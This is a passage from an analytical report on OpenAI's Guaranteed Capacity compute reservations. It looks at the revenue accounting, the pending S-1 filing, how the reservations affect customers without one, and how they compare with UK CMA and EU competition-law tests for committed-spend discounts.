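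Quinn is right about how the accounts should work, and an auditor should catch a company that recorded the whole invoice as revenue. But companies define annualised revenue themselves, and auditors do not normally check it. In April, Friar said that OpenAI already measured its revenue as a listed company would, according to Associated Press' *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). That is reassuring, but it comes from OpenAI rather than an independent source.

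An outsider can test the claim by comparing the annualised figure with revenue for a whole quarter. Rolfes gives OpenAI's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 as $5.7 billion, or $22.8 billion at a yearly rate, and its annualised revenue as about $25 billion. The difference would be explained if revenue in the latest month was about 10% above the quarter's average, which is normal for a company growing this fast. So there is no sign that prepayments inflated the figure in spring. These figures predate Guaranteed Capacity, so the test is worth repeating when OpenAI publishes newer accounts.

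Expired commitments could mislead investors even if everyone follows the rules. If OpenAI recorded the $3 million shortfall from the earlier example in December, this would add $36 million to an annual revenue figure calculated by multiplying December's revenue by 12. The $3 million would be real revenue, but it would come from a customer that wanted less than it had bought and might well not renew. Investors should ask how much revenue comes from expired commitments and whether that amount is growing.

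### The stock-market filing

OpenAI has not yet published its S-1, the registration statement a US company files with the market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), when it plans to sell shares to the public. The S-1 could contain the answers to these questions. OpenAI filed a confidential version on 8 June 2026 and said it had not decided when to go public.

OpenAI has since pointed to 2027 for its IPO. In September, Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in early November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). In December he called 2027 "most likely" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*).

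OpenAI has to make the S-1 public at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Until then, customers and competitors have to rely on leaks for figures such as the $665 billion. A customer who signs a one-year commitment now could probably read the S-1 before deciding whether to renew, but one who signs for three years would have to wait much longer to act on it.

Anthropic's S-1 is already public, and its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) updated it on 2 November. The filing discloses customer commitments as a total. TMTPost's *Anthropic未履行合同金额138亿美元，预计未来12个月确认75%* (2026) reports that remaining performance obligations were $13.8 billion on 30 September and that Anthropic expected to record about 75% of that as revenue within 12 months.

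That is a small amount compared with Anthropic's revenue, which was $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Customers had committed only about $3.5 billion for the period beyond the next 12 months, so large three-year commitments must be rare there. The total may omit some contracts, because US rules let companies exclude those that last a year or less.

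Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Its customers have promised it about $1.50 for every $100 it has promised to suppliers. Its obligations stretch over two decades, so it doesn't need to match them with customer contracts today, but it depends on customers, most of whom are free to leave.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic is trying to change that by moving enterprise customers to non-cancelable contracts of several years, with a minimum spend and discounted tokens. Apart from the promise of access, these terms are much the same as Guaranteed Capacity's. Progress looks slow. Between June and September, Anthropic's remaining performance obligations rose 28%, from $10.8 billion, while its quarterly revenue rose 47%. Customers increased their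 use faster than their commitments, which is sensible when prices are falling and new models arrive every few months.

When OpenAI's S-1 comes out, it should show the company's remaining performance obligations, the share due after 12 months, and when its purchase commitments fall due. If the share due after 12 months is well above Anthropic's 25%, OpenAI has probably sold many long commitments. The S-1 is unlikely to show how many tokens per minute OpenAI has guaranteed, because accounting rules require dollar amounts. OpenAI could therefore report healthy finances and still have promised more peak capacity than it can supply.

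### Signs that supply is falling behind sales

A customer can watch for a shortage without access to OpenAI's accounts. No sign in the table is conclusive, because each has a plausible harmless explanation.

| Sign | Recent evidence | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A large site opens late | Two buildings at Abilene missed their March 2026 date | OpenAI can rent replacement capacity |
| OpenAI stops taking new customers | It paused sign-ups to its $200 plan in September 2026 | A launch causes a brief surge |
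| A new model goes to a few customers first | GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 | OpenAI wants to test the model on a small group |
| OpenAI buys more compute at short notice | No published figure; Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in one quarter | Demand grew unexpectedly, but customers still got served |
| Sales staff offer smaller reservations or later start dates | The customer's own quotes | The shortage affects only one model |
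| 503 errors increase on an uncommitted account | The customer's own logs | A fault at one site or cloud provider |
| Customer commitments grow faster than running capacity | Not public before the S-1 | Newer chips process more tokens per megawatt |

Several signs of a compute shortage in the same month are much more informative than one. In September 2026, OpenAI limited early access to Astra, paused sign-ups for its $200 plan and then changed its pricing tiers. It announced the new tiers on 29 September at its annual developer day, alongside a tool called dots. Albergotti argued that the tiers were more revealing than dots because they pointed to a compute bottleneck.

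He has a point about always-on assistants. A chat user needs compute for a few seconds at a time, whereas an assistant that works in the background may need it all day. With a flat monthly price, OpenAI would have no good way to limit that use when machines are scarce. But new tiers would make sense even if OpenAI had plenty of idle machines, because it would still have to pay for the electricity and chips. The tiers alone show that heavy use is expensive to serve, but they don't show that OpenAI can't serve it.

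OpenAI's price cuts in September and November suggest that any shortage was limited to some models and some hours. A buyer should therefore look for signs of scarcity in the model it uses, at the hours it needs it. If the buyer can easily reserve that model at short notice and rarely gets 503 errors on a test account with no commitment, it has little reason to pay for a guarantee three years ahead.

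## Assessing the effect on other customers and on competition

In the short run, a guarantee changes which customers OpenAI serves in a shortage, not how many. Over several years, it may also affect how much compute OpenAI builds and how easily rivals can win its customers.

### Customers without a reservation

Suppose OpenAI has 100 units of capacity for business customers and has guaranteed 60 of them. In a busy hour, customers without a guarantee want 50 units. For comparison, the table begins with a case where nobody has a guarantee and OpenAI refuses the same share of everyone's requests.

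| Situation | Large customers get | Others get | Others are short by | Idle units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guarantee, large customers want 60 | 54.5 | 45.5 | 4.5 (9%) | 0 |
| Guarantee, large customers use all 60 | 60 | 40 | 10 (20%) | 0 |
| Guarantee, large customers use 40, OpenAI lends out the rest | 40 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Guarantee, large customers use 40, OpenAI holds the rest back | 40 | 40 | 10 (20%) | 20 |

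When the large customers want all 60 units, OpenAI refuses 10 units of requests with or without the guarantee. The guarantee moves all the refusals to the other customers, whose refusal rate more than doubles.

Customers without guaranteed capacity also bear the whole shortage when an accident cuts supply. If a fault takes out 10 of the 100 units while demand is at its peak, they are short by 20 units, or 40% of what they want. If no one had a guarantee, every customer would be short by about 18%.

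Lending out idle capacity makes a big difference. OpenAI should be able to do it, because guaranteed customers share machines with everyone else and most requests finish quickly enough for OpenAI to take the capacity back when those customers need it. Lending also earns OpenAI extra revenue from units a customer has already paid for. OpenAI would have to do the lending itself, because its standard terms forbid customers to resell access.

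But committed customers may leave little to lend. A company that has fallen behind on its commitment has a reason to run work it would otherwise skip, since it owes the money anyway. *Appendix V* of the UK Competition and Markets Authority's (CMA) cloud services investigation cites interviews in which some customers said they used certain services only to meet their spending targets. If the large customers in the example filled their 20 idle units with such work, the others would again be short by 10. The interviews don't show how common this is, and the CMA did not think the evidence was strong enough to raise a concern.

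### Whether commitments pay for new capacity

The best argument that commitments help everyone is that they let a supplier build sooner. In the example, 5.5 extra units would leave the other customers as well served as they would have been without the guarantee, and 10 would end the shortage. That is a modest requirement for a company that tripled its compute in 2025. But machines count towards it only if OpenAI wouldn't have bought them without the commitments.

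The evidence from cloud computing is weak. According to the CMA's provisional report, *Cloud Infrastructure Services* (2025), AWS and Microsoft said customers' commitments were one of several factors in deciding when to invest. Another provider said its investments were not directly linked to commitments. Its customers could spend the committed money on any product in any region, so the totals could not reliably predict demand in a particular place. The CMA received no empirical evidence that more certain demand had lowered prices for customers.

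Guaranteed Capacity customers can also spend on any product, though OpenAI's sign-up form asked about expected usage and data location, which should improve its forecasts. oracore.dev's *OpenAI sells compute reservations to big customers* calls the offer partly "a finance move". That is plausible, but as calculated earlier, three-year commitments from every enterprise customer would have covered only about 4% of what OpenAI had promised its suppliers.

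The first round probably financed very little new compute. OpenAI wrote on its launch page that it "has made long-term investments in infrastructure", and Altman described selling a current allocation. Both statements suggest that OpenAI was selling compute it had already arranged. Later rounds could pay for new machines, but these take a year or more to arrive, while a guarantee can displace other customers as soon as it starts.

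### Whether the shortage moves to smaller customers

Large companies are the most likely to hold guarantees. In the cloud market, the CMA found that customers with spending commitments were a very small share of AWS' and Microsoft's UK customers but accounted for a significant part of cloud spending. Commitments were much more common among customers spending over $500,000 a year.

Start-ups also have good reason not to commit, because they may be sure of almost none of their future spending. If OpenAI ties access to spending, the companies least able to predict their needs will have the weakest claim to capacity.

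None of this proves that small customers are getting worse service, but OpenAI's status page averages over all customers, so a rise in refused requests among small ones could easily go unnoticed. Many small customers could also avoid any such problem. A university researcher can use the Batch service overnight, and a small firm can pay for Fast mode or send its requests to another company's model. The most exposed customer is a start-up with live users, thin margins and a product that works well on only one OpenAI model.

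A start-up that competes with OpenAI's own products has a further problem, because Altman promised to keep enough capacity for ChatGPT and Codex. A small coding-tool company, for example, could have lower priority for compute than both the guaranteed customers and its main competitor. A competition regulator might reasonably worry about this more than about the discount.

### How the UK regulator judged committed spending

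Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, warned in its 2023 *Cloud services market study final report* that discounts for committed spending can encourage customers to use a single cloud provider. The Competition and Markets Authority then investigated. The agreements it studied closely resemble Guaranteed Capacity, except that they don't promise access.

The CMA was concerned that a provider could use the spending a customer can't easily move to keep the spending the customer could take elsewhere. In the CMA's hypothetical example, a customer needs 100 units at £1 each. The customer can't realistically move 78 of them ("sticky" demand) but would consider a rival for the other 22 ("contestable" demand). Its current provider offers a 10% discount for buying at least 75 units, or 11% for committing to at least 95.

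A customer that buys all 100 units from the original provider pays £89. If it moves 22 units to a rival, it pays the original provider £70.20 for the other 78, so the rival can charge at most £18.80 for the 22 units. The rival must offer a discount of about 15%, although the original provider raised its own discount by only one percentage point.

Suppose the rival's costs are 85p a unit. It would make about 10p in total by winning all 22 units of contestable demand. It would earn more, 20p, by winning only the five units that the customer can move without losing the 11% discount.

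The CMA then checked whether this happens in practice, using agreements that UK customers signed with AWS between April 2017 and September 2023. In *Appendix U*, the CMA assumed that customers could not move any of their existing commitment and that their demand grew by 10% to 150%, then calculated the discount a rival would need to offer to win the new demand. A rival as profitable as AWS could compete profitably in 99.9% of the scenarios, and a significantly less profitable one in 98.4%. The less profitable rival would do best by competing for all the new demand in 97.7% of scenarios, or 94.7% when weighted by the size of the commitment.

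These percentages are not probabilities. In half of the scenarios demand grows by at least 80%, and rivals failed most often when growth was low. AWS had used the same range of growth in its own analysis, and the range is still reasonable for a three-year agreement, because UK cloud spending grew by nearly 30% a year from 2020 to 2024, enough to more than double in three years. Assuming that all existing spending is sticky also made the test stricter. The analysis is weaker for Microsoft, because its data was too poor for the same test and the CMA assumed that Microsoft's results would be broadly similar.

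The CMA concluded in its final decision, *Cloud Services Market Investigation* (July 2025), that these agreements are widespread and influence where customers place their work, but do not harm competition in their current form. It had warned in its provisional report that this could change if the market no longer grew quickly or if providers used fewer, wider discount bands.

CISPE (2025), a trade association of European cloud companies, complained that the CMA's final report sidelined smaller providers and treated the matter as a dispute between giants. But when the CMA asked smaller providers how larger companies' commitments had affected them, only one gave examples.

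The CMA has since concentrated on other obstacles to switching. The final decision recommended investigating whether AWS and Microsoft should have "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose special rules on them. In March 2026, the CMA's board chose voluntary steps by the companies instead. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) lists the fees for moving data out, how well different clouds work together, and Microsoft's software licences as areas for action, but not committed spending. The law firm Macfarlanes objects in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026) that the CMA has no statutory means of enforcing the companies' promises.

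*UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by October both companies had dropped their fees for customers who move their data to another provider. The CMA plans another update in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a full cloud investigation. It will decide by 13 February 2027 whether to give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). That case matters to OpenAI as a seller because the CMA wants to check whether Microsoft's customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot.

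### The loyalty-discount test in EU law

EU competition law forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. A loyalty discount, which a customer gets for buying all or most of what it needs from one supplier, can be an abuse. One test is whether a rival with the same costs as the dominant company could match the price on the contestable spending without making a loss. The CMA's calculation is a version of this test that also allows for less efficient rivals.

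In the best-known case, the European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 over rebates to computer makers. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice sent the case back to a lower court, which had not examined Intel's objections to the Commission's use of the test. The lower court found errors in the Commission's analysis and annulled the fine in 2022. Regulators can prove an abuse in other ways, but a company that can show its discount passes the test has a strong defence.

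Suppose a company buys $10 million of model use a year at list price and could move $3 million of it to a rival. OpenAI offers 15% off if the company commits to the full amount, which brings the bill to $8.5 million. The most a rival can charge for the $3 million of work depends on the discount OpenAI would give on the remaining $7 million.

| Discount on the remaining $7 million | Company pays OpenAI | Most a rival can charge | Rival's price per dollar at list price |
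|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $5.95 million | $2.55 million | 85 cents |
| 10% | $6.30 million | $2.20 million | 73 cents |
| None | $7.00 million | $1.50 million | 50 cents |

If it costs OpenAI 60 cents to serve a dollar's worth of use (an invented figure), an equally efficient rival could match the offer unless the customer would lose its whole discount by moving business to the rival. The result also depends on how much business the customer can move. If it could move only $1 million and would still get 10% off the other $9 million, the rival could charge at most 40 cents on the dollar and would lose money.

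The size of the headline discount is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to its effect on competition. Under this test, a 15% discount that applies at every level of spending is harmless, but the same discount can shut out an efficient rival if customers must reach a high spending threshold to get it.

### Applying these cases to Guaranteed Capacity

OpenAI has not published its discount bands, so only a buyer can run the test on Guaranteed Capacity, by asking for quotes at two levels of commitment. If OpenAI quotes $6.3 million for $7 million of use and $8.5 million for $10 million, the last $3 million of use costs the buyer $2.2 million. A rival then has to offer more than 27% off list price to win that part of the buyer's work.

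A case against OpenAI under EU law would first have to show that OpenAI is dominant, which would be difficult while Anthropic sells models of similar quality on a large scale. Customers of AI models also seem less tied to their supplier than cloud customers, fewer than 1% of whom switch each year, according to the CMA. The code-review service CodeRabbit switched quickly, though one company is weak evidence.

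Guaranteed Capacity is harder to compete with than an ordinary discount because it also promises access. If OpenAI reduces a customer's secured capacity when the customer commits less, a rival has to make up for the lost capacity as well as the lost discount, which a test that looks only at prices would miss. Suppose the company in the example expects the lost capacity to cost it $300,000 in refused requests. With a 10% discount on the remaining use, the most a rival can charge falls from $2.2 million to $1.9 million, or 63 cents on the dollar.

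Falling prices are a better reason not to assume that the CMA's conclusion applies here. Once a customer has signed, moving committed work to a rival saves it nothing, because it owes OpenAI the money anyway. Until the contract ends, rivals can realistically compete only for use above the commitment. The CMA found plenty of such use in the cloud because spending was growing quickly. But the company described earlier committed $8.5 million in May 2026 and needed only $5.7 million of use because it moved to each new Sol model. It had no use above its commitment, although it was processing as many tokens as before. Price cuts would therefore leave rivals less of a signed customer's spending to compete for, even though they usually help competition.

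In July 2025, the CMA found that AI had not yet materially changed competition in cloud services, and that the customers renting AI computing power were mainly a small number of model developers. It expected AI to matter more over time. These findings do not settle how Guaranteed Capacity affects competition, because the CMA made them ten months before OpenAI launched the product, and it was examining cloud companies, not a model developer that sells multi-year access to its own models.
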